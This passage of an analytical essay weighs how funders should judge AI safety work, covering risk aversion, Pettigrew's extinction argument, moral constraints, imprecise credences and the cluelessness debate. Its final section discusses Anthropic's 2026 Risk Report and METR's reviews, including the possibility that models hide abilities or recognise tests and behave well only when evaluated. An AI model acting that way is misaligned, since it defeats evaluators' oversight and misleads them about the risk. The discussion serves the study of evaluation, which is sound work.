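Caution about uncertain probabilities can have the same result. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, two people each bet on a ball from an urn, one on black and the other on red, and a winning bet saves lives. One urn is half black and half red. The other has an unknown mixture, but a win from it saves slightly more lives. Out of caution, both people choose the known urn. But exactly one of them will win whenever both choose the same urn, so they would have saved more lives by both choosing the unknown one. The argument therefore also applies to models such as EDM, if the caution concerns the difference one makes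 oneself.

### Defences and revisions

Some people defend difference-making risk aversion as a practical strategy. Nobody knows how much value the world contains, but a donor may have a fair idea of what her donation adds. She might therefore do more good by avoiding actions that could make things worse than by trying to assess the value of the whole world. Similarly, parents may do more good by looking after their own children than by trying to look after everybody's.

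In the example with worlds worth 0 and 10, inaction is the worse prospect only because the action helps when the world is bad and does harm when it is good. If the harm and benefit are independent of the state of the world, the action can produce a world worth −9, worse than any outcome of inaction, so refusing it would be more reasonable. A donor could reserve difference-making risk aversion for such cases.

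The same ignorance about the rest of the world undermines this defence. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, if people are uncertain enough about background value, many options with higher expected value also stochastically dominate their rivals. Suppose an action has an even chance of +11 or −9, and the value of the rest of the world follows a two-sided exponential distribution. If that value is typically 100 units from its centre, the action improves the chance of reaching every level of total value. If it is typically only 20 units away, the action reduces the chance of reaching some levels. The result also requires tails that don't thin out too fast. These conditions may often hold for a donor, because one person's contribution is tiny compared with everything else in the world.

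Other defenders hold that making a difference is valuable in itself. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely, though both took the same risk, so actual effects seem to matter morally. Many people think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total happiness. Perhaps improvement is valuable in itself, in addition to the level of happiness it reaches.

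Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who are cautious in this way really want their own lives to be meaningful. They compare such people to a woman who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before a better-placed rescuer can. But people also object when others waste money. A donor might move millions from malnourished children to insect farms while believing that insects have only a 1% chance of being sentient. Onlookers might protest that the money would almost certainly do nothing, and they would hardly be worrying about the meaning of the donor's life.

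These intuitions support caring about the actual effects of one's actions, but they don't show that possible harm should count for more than equally large possible good. The driver's case concerns how to judge people afterwards. If improvement has extra value, deterioration presumably has equal extra disvalue, and a person could still maximise expected value while counting both.

*Better difference-making views*, whose author has considerable sympathy for this kind of caution, tries to remove the faults instead. One proposal is to rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then compare outcomes of the same rank. In the example, this compares 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so the action counts as a certain gain of 1. Nobody who follows this rule would choose a stochastically dominated option. But the rule no longer depends on the difference an action makes in any actual circumstance,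 which the original view was meant to capture.

Another proposal is to give less than proportional weight to both large harms and large benefits, using an S-shaped function such as the arctangent. This treats benefits and harms symmetrically, so remote chances of disaster no longer prevent all action. The steeper the curve is around zero, the less the size of an effect matters, and in the extreme case only the probabilities of benefit and harm matter. Of the views here, this one therefore comes closest to using the probability of net benefit as the test, and it has the same weakness. Someone using the arctangent would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 1,000, although the average result is a loss of 394.

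A third approach compares each option with every other, not just with inaction, which can make people less cautious. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Compared with the second option, the first has a tiny chance of being worse by almost a million lives, and a risk-averse function gives that loss extra weight. *Better difference-making views* concludes that such approaches could favour risky long-term projects even more than expected value does. The revised views avoid the main objections mostly by giving up the special concern about doing harm.

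### When caution recommends extinction

Aversion to bad outcomes for the world avoids those objections because it doesn't depend on who causes the outcomes. But it can have an even more disturbing implication. Pettigrew considers four possible futures for humanity and two charities, one that works to prevent extinction and one that works to bring it about painlessly. Each could change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Value is measured in years of extremely happy human life, and the last column uses Buchak's theory with an exponent of 1.5.

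| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation to the first charity has an expected value of about a billion years of happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, so it does more harm than good, and the second charity is the best choice. This risk aversion is moderate, since a person with this exponent would accept 35 birds for certain instead of an even chance of 100.

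Pettigrew then argues that even people who are not risk-averse may have to accept this conclusion. He imagines a climber leading eight people who cannot discuss whether to attempt a dangerous final section. Five would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because someone whose choice for others might seriously harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He concludes that since most people are risk-averse, anyone who decides about humanity's future should also be risk-averse.

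The result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, someone with an exponent of 1.5 prefers to prevent extinction. With an exponent of 1.6, the happy future must be more than about eight times as valuable. If both charities also spend money on improving future lives, someone with an exponent of 1.5 soon prefers survival, while someone with an exponent of 2 may still prefer extinction after much larger improvements.

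Pettigrew remains agnostic about what follows from his argument, and doesn't claim to have shown that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist account of value or with judging acts by their consequences. A third possibility is that Buchak's theory of risk is wrong. Most cautious people would surely refuse to end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future. If they would, the theory misdescribes their caution, and their ordinary choices are weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

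Pettigrew's results also explain why REU gave positive scores in Rethink Priorities' study. In that model, humanity could lose a valuable future but could not have a miserable one, though the report mentions suffering risks as a possible extension. If a miserable future is possible, a project's value to a cautious person depends on which danger it reduces. Pettigrew's miserable future could arise if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else. Work to stop a few people from using AI to seize power would make that future less likely, so it would look better under this kind of risk aversion than work that only ensures survival.

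### Constraints against doing harm

Many people believe it is wrong to cause some harms even if doing so would lead to a better result overall. Moral philosophers call a rule against causing such harms a constraint. Liam Murphy, whom Greaves and colleagues quote, explains that a constraint against killing gives each person the aim of not killing, rather than the aim of minimizing the number of killings. In Bernard Williams's famous example, a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Most philosophers think Jim should shoot, but those who accept constraints think he has very strong reasons not to.

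Constraints are a better basis for giving harm extra weight than difference-making risk aversion. They openly limit the pursuit of good outcomes, so forbidding an action that would improve the world's prospects doesn't count against them. Greaves and colleagues allow for this, since they criticise cautious preferences only as expressions of benevolence. But they add that people who want to make a difference usually intend to be benevolent, and those people can't easily appeal to a constraint instead. A constraint against harm also gives no reason to avoid work that would probably have no effect, so it doesn't support the part of difference-making risk aversion that penalises failure.

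The probability of net benefit is mostly the wrong figure for applying a constraint, because it concerns the total of all effects, while a constraint concerns what a person does to others. A project that secretly tests a manipulative chatbot on vulnerable people might be 99% likely to do good overall and still be wrong. Another project might have a 45% chance of being net negative only because it could draw money away from better work. That would be unfortunate, but it probably wouldn't violate anyone's rights.

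The baseline also matters differently for constraints. If someone else would have done the same dangerous work at an AI company, an employee's X may be zero, but she has still contributed to any harm that follows. A person who takes constraints seriously therefore needs to know how likely her work is to cause or contribute to serious harm to people who have not accepted the risk, how bad that harm would be, and how direct her part in it is. Of the main ways safety work can do harm, speeding up dangerous technology and giving false assurance seem much closer to violating a constraint than displacing better work does.

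A constraint against causing harm is hard to apply when harm is only possible. A ban on any chance of causing death would forbid driving. A limit on the risk of each act would let small risks add up to a large one, and ignoring very small probabilities has a similar problem. If a funder may approve any project with no more than a 1% chance of serious harm, she may approve a hundred of them. If each has a 1% chance and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does serious harm is about 63%.

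She could instead give extra weight to harm that a project would itself do. If all the harm from the project at the start of this section is of this kind and she counts it double, the value is 0.55 − 2 × 0.405 = −0.26, and the break-even probability rises from 47% to 64%. Rethink Priorities similarly represents theories such as deontology by giving each option a single number, but acknowledges that the numbers only approximate the theories' recommendations and don't reflect the reasoning behind them.

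With this method, the funder has to split the 45% chance of harm by type. Suppose only 10 of the 45 percentage points come from harm the project would do itself, and the other 35 come from crowding out better work. The value is then 0.55 − 0.9 × (0.35 + 2 × 0.10) = 0.055, and she can fund the project, even though its probability of net benefit is still 55%.

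## Whether the expected value can be estimated at all

To get from a probability of net benefit to an expected value, a funder needs the sizes of the good and the harm, and nobody has measured these for AI safety work. Using the probability alone doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody has measured that either, and it depends on many of the same unknowns, such as how governments and rival companies would react. If she can give only ranges for these quantities, she can still work out what follows from them.

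### Calculating with ranges

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief expressed as a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. For instance, a funder might think that a project's chance of helping lies between 55% and 65%, without finding any number in that range better supported than the rest. This is different from thinking all the numbers equally likely, which would let her average them to get 60%.

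Strictly speaking, her belief is a set of probability distributions over the size and direction of the effects. Each distribution gives the project an expected value, so she has a range of expected values. (With infinite tails on both sides, there may be no expected value.) The simplest rule for acting on such a range is maximality, under which she should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in her set. If the distributions disagree about which option is better, she may choose either.

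Dividing the basic formula by D gives an expected value of p × U/D − (1 − p), in multiples of the downside. This value is lowest when p and U/D are both at their lowest, and highest when both are at their highest.

| | Project with better odds | Project with a larger upside |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of helping, p | 55% to 65% | 40% to 50% |
| Upside divided by downside, U/D | 0.5 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Lowest expected value | 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 = −0.175D | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = +0.2D |
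| Highest expected value | 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 = +0.95D | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = +1.5D |

The project with better odds is more likely to help than to harm on every admissible probability, but its expected value may be negative, so maximality doesn't settle whether to fund it. The project with a larger upside always has a positive expected value, even though it is never more likely to help than to harm. A funder who relied on the probability of net benefit because the sizes of the benefits and harms were uncertain would approve the first project and might well reject the second, which is the only one she has a clear reason to fund.

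She can also use the ranges to decide what to investigate. For the project with better odds, learning p exactly would not tell her whether the expected value is positive, because even at 65% it runs from −0.025D to +0.95D. If she learned that U/D is above 0.82, she would know that the expected value is positive for every p in the range.

Recording a separate range for each quantity can make her beliefs look vaguer than they are. Suppose she is undecided between two views of a project. On one, p is 55% and U/D is 2, which gives an expected value of +0.65D. On the other, p is 65% and U/D is 0.6, which gives +0.04D. The expected value is positive on both views. If she records only that p is between 55% and 65% and U/D is between 0.6 and 2, the lowest expected value becomes −0.12D, which comes from combining a p of 55% with a U/D of 0.6, a pairing found in neither view.

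Two options can also have a clear ranking when their ranges of estimated value overlap. If two teams would run the same project with the same effects, the team that would do it for less money is the better choice whatever the probability distribution over those effects, even if nobody can tell whether the project is good.

### The case against always having a best guess

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people shouldn't always reduce such ranges to a best guess. One of his examples is work to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. But it might come too early, when AI systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to apply to them. Unused computing power and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause and make later progress more abrupt. It's also possible that only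 the careful developers would obey. DiGiovanni imagines someone who thinks hard about this and still can't say whether working on a pause is more likely to lower existential risk or raise it, but who doesn't find the two sides equally strong. If forced to guess, she would say "lower", but the answer would feel arbitrary to her.

A small piece of new evidence shows how her state of mind differs from a 50% credence. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Suppose the number rises to 40,000. Someone who was at exactly 50% should now lean towards the pause. Someone whose credence ranged from, say, 40% to 70% might move to a range of 41% to 71%, but she still can't say which result is more likely.

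She could average over her range, but DiGiovanni argues that the weights would be as hard to justify as the single number they produce, and that equal weights give different answers depending on how the problem is described. For example, suppose that p is 50% and the ratio of upside to downside, U/D, lies between 0.5 and 2. If D is 1 and every value of U/D in that range is equally likely, U averages 1.25 and the expected value is 0.625 − 0.5 = +0.125. But D/U also lies between 0.5 and 2. If U is 1 and every value of D/U in that range is equally likely, D averages 1.25 and the expected value is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, so the project no longer looks worth doing.

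In the pause example, only the chance that a pause lowers the risk is uncertain, and the sign of the expected value can still be clear. With a credence between 40% and 70%, the expected value is positive throughout if the upside (U) is more than one and a half times the downside (D). DiGiovanni would presumably answer that the sizes of U and D are just as hard to judge. He stresses that such decisions depend on many variables at once, so moderate imprecision in each can add up to severe imprecision in the result. If U/D can also be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the expected value of the pause ranges from −0.4D to +1.1D.

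He later extended the argument to nearly everything an altruist might do. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, lists its three premises before disputing them:

- To prefer one action to another because of its overall consequences, a person needs grounds for expecting that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
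- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds, and the two expected values are incomparable.
- Her understanding is in fact that coarse, partly because many possible consequences have never occurred to her.

It follows that impartial concern for all consequences doesn't justify preferring any action over another. Where maximality permits several options, DiGiovanni suggests either choosing on other moral grounds, such as a duty to end ongoing atrocities or a constraint against harm, or thinking more about how to decide. He doesn't conclude that people should do nothing or pick at random.

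### Replies from the 2026 debate

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on these arguments in 2026. Chappell grants that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best, but thinks this falls well short of cluelessness. He takes cluelessness to mean that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated, and he considers it premature to rule out reaching one. This is a fair point about questions that people have barely studied, but it is less helpful to a funder who must decide this year, when the investigation may take decades.

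Chappell also separates how to arrive at a credence from which credence the evidence supports. The evidence might support a precise credence even though nobody can describe a method for finding it. DiGiovanni discussed a similar point with another critic, who wrote that every belief ultimately rests on something without further justification. DiGiovanni replied that such estimates are not basic beliefs, so they need reasons, and that having to make a choice is not a reason for any particular number. Even if Chappell is right that a correct number exists, it can guide a funder only if her estimates tend to be close to it.

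Chappell's most general argument is that we should be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all three premises are true. A commenter responded by imagining an "Anti-Richard", who thinks nuclear war would be good on balance because the survivors might be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Richard Chappell over him. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure could settle this or any other philosophical dispute, and that people have to weigh the actual claims. That seems right about nuclear war, where hardly anyone holds the opposite view. Disagreements over AI safety work are less one-sided. Carlsmith and Zarkesh both knew Anthropic well and came to different views of it, so an observer can't dismiss either view as one that only an imaginary opponent would hold.

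According to Chappell, consequences that we know nothing about give us no reason for or against an action, so we should act on the reasons we do know about. Saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and our ignorance about the distant future doesn't change that. He draws support from the philosopher Caspar Hare, who imagines two holidays so different that a person can't rank them, even with $20 added to either one. Each ticket is in a sealed bag, and one of the bags also contains $20. Hare argues that she should take the bag with the money, although she knows that she won't be able to rank the two packages once she sees the tickets.

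The commenter read this as the old claim that unknown effects cancel out exactly, which many philosophers reject. The example also works only if she has no idea which ticket is in which bag. People assessing a pause, or a job at a frontier lab, have many relevant considerations on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Chappell accepts that such cases are less straightforward and come down to judgement calls, so this reply helps little with AI safety.

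His last proposal is that visible, short-run value predicts long-run value, so actions that look good now are more likely than not to turn out well. He offers this as a default with many exceptions. In AI safety, people argue about the exceptions. For example, RLHF made models visibly more helpful, and its critics object to the consequences of that improvement.

Another critic argued that unconsidered consequences are a problem for everybody, since even someone eating a sandwich can't rule out a danger she has never thought of. DiGiovanni answers that credences are imprecise in everyday life too, but that everyday decisions rarely depend on the imprecision. Any reasonable probabilities favour eating the sandwich, whereas different reasonable probabilities about the far future favour different actions.

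The same critic pointed out that geopolitical forecasters also face possibilities they haven't thought of, yet their precise forecasts do better than chance. DiGiovanni had already questioned whether this skill extends to the far future, where there is no direct evidence of anyone's accuracy. The critic replied that this reasoning would also rule out using forecasters' record up to 2025 to judge their predictions for 2027. However, people will be able to check the 2027 predictions, as they did the earlier ones. Nobody has scored a forecast of the net benefit of AI safety work, so the forecasters' record is at best weak evidence that such estimates are accurate.

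The critic also found the signatures example unconvincing and would describe the person in it as wavering. Each time she thinks further, her credence shifts more than 6,000 signatures would shift it, but she can still act on whatever she believes when she stops. DiGiovanni replied that the example only illustrates what follows from imprecise credences and was not meant as an argument for having them. The argument for them is that a single number would be arbitrary, and the two have different intuitions about that.

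### A disagreement at 53% and 45%

In an earlier forum exchange, two people discussed whether persuading altruists to focus on the long-term future does more good than harm. One thought people could act on the balance of probabilities while looking for more information. The other, a sceptic, asked the first to imagine putting the probability of net benefit at 53% while Alice, an equally thoughtful person, put it at 45%, and saw no reason to trust either guess. The first replied that 53% would give them some reason to go ahead, and that 45% would give Alice some reason to try to stop them, perhaps through a bargain that served both their aims.

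This reply assumes that the good (U) and the harm (D) would be about the same size. At 53%, the expected value is positive only if U/D is above 0.47/0.53, or 0.89. At 45%, it is negative only if U/D is below 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The two expected values should therefore have opposite signs only if U/D is between 0.89 and 1.22.

| Size of the good and the harm | Expected value at 53% | Expected value at 45% | Who should support the outreach |
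|---|---|---|---|
| Harm twice as large (U = 1, D = 2) | −0.41 | −0.65 | Neither |
| Equal (U = 1, D = 1) | +0.06 | −0.10 | Only the person at 53% |
| Good twice as large (U = 2, D = 1) | +0.59 | +0.35 | Both |

In the top and bottom rows, they have nothing to negotiate. They could spend hours trying to bring 53% and 45% closer together, when they would both know what to do if they roughly agreed on the sizes. If they disagree mainly about the sizes, comparing their probabilities hides this.

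The person at 53% also thought that cluelessness would matter in practice only if everyone ought to be at exactly 50%. The sceptic correctly replied that suspending judgement is different from having a 50% credence. Even at exactly 50%, as with Karnofsky's almost even odds, the sizes of the possible benefits and harms can still determine whether the expected value is positive or negative.

This correction doesn't answer the sceptic's main challenge. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, suggests that the case for reducing existential risk depends on whether we should trust the judgement calls behind our best guesses about the long-term future. Estimating expected value takes more of these calls than estimating the probability of net benefit, because we have to judge the sizes of the benefits and harms as well as their odds. But leaving out the sizes is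 also a judgement, since it amounts to treating them as equal.

### Whether research can settle the sign

On DiGiovanni's view, funders who can study only some of the factors that determine whether a pause helps may remain undecided about it. Suppose a funder can study how quickly safety research would progress during a pause, but not how the world's governments would behave afterwards. If the sign of the expected value still depends on what governments do, she may finish the research as undecided as she began. Similarly, for the project with better odds, learning p exactly would still leave the sign of its expected value open. Research into U/D could settle it, so whether partial research helps depends on which factors she can study.

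*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026) objects that if people can ever escape cluelessness about some class of actions, taking steps to do so should at least sometimes be better than acting at random. The post argues that learning works in much the same way in many fields, and that it would be odd if caring impartially about everyone were the exception. DiGiovanni had argued that even private reflection can backfire, because it can draw a person's attention to certain strategies and lead her to attempt something worse than she otherwise would have. The post replies that people's future selves may be similar enough to their present selves to make this risk small.

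The same post also acknowledges the difficulty that new information can widen a range of probabilities. In an invented example, a funder is considering a project that will do 2D of good if a fair coin lands heads and D of harm if it lands tails. The expected value is 0.5 × 2D − 0.5 × D = +0.5D, so she approves it. Her credence in an unrelated claim, about which she knows very little, runs from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows both answers then tells her only that they match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. The chance of heads now equals the chance that the claim is true, so it also runs from 10% to 90%, and the expected value runs from −0.7D to +1.7D. The range would have been the same if she had heard that the answers didn't match.

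Whatever she hears, she loses the clear verdict she had. She can predict this, so she might pay not to hear it. The earlier formula for the value of information implies that learning something can never make her own decision worse in expectation, but that result assumes a single probability distribution and can fail with a set of them.

One reader who now works on animal welfare commented under the post that, without DiGiovanni's essays, they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety, probably on preventing astronomical suffering. Choosing animal welfare over AI safety because of these arguments may be inconsistent, since work for animals also has long-run effects that nobody can add up. The choice makes sense for someone who has stopped comparing total consequences and is choosing for other reasons, as DiGiovanni recommends.

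### How well evaluators can measure severe harm

If any of the relevant quantities can be measured, the danger from existing AI models should be among them, because companies and outside evaluators can test the models directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries at length to estimate that danger for its models as of mid-July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

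The rating depends on a chain of claims, most of which give likelihoods in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in this way. Suppose "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 55% and 75%. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail is then between 0.25% and 2.25%. The upper figure is nine times the lower, and calculating the expected harm would also require an estimate of the damage.

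In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions.

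Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

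Anthropic itself lists several reasons for doubt. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than its tests show, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, and they may recognise tests more often than expected. The last possibility could weaken several of the report's arguments at once. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, both its clean record and its good results in a new assessment are less reassuring.

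Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities, which is also becoming harder to do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions or focused on the wrong measures of success.

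METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI will automate research and development, also support Anthropic's overall rating but raise doubts about the details. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's February report alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later information persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR had far more access to private data when it assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

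Evaluators can therefore make an informed judgement that severe harm is unlikely for now, but they can't yet put its probability within a narrow range. Calculating the expected value of safety work would also require them to estimate how much higher the risk would be without that work. If the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, the safeguards have so far brought little benefit for these models. The safeguards will matter more as models become more capable, but METR's reviewers could not tell from the report how well they would then perform.
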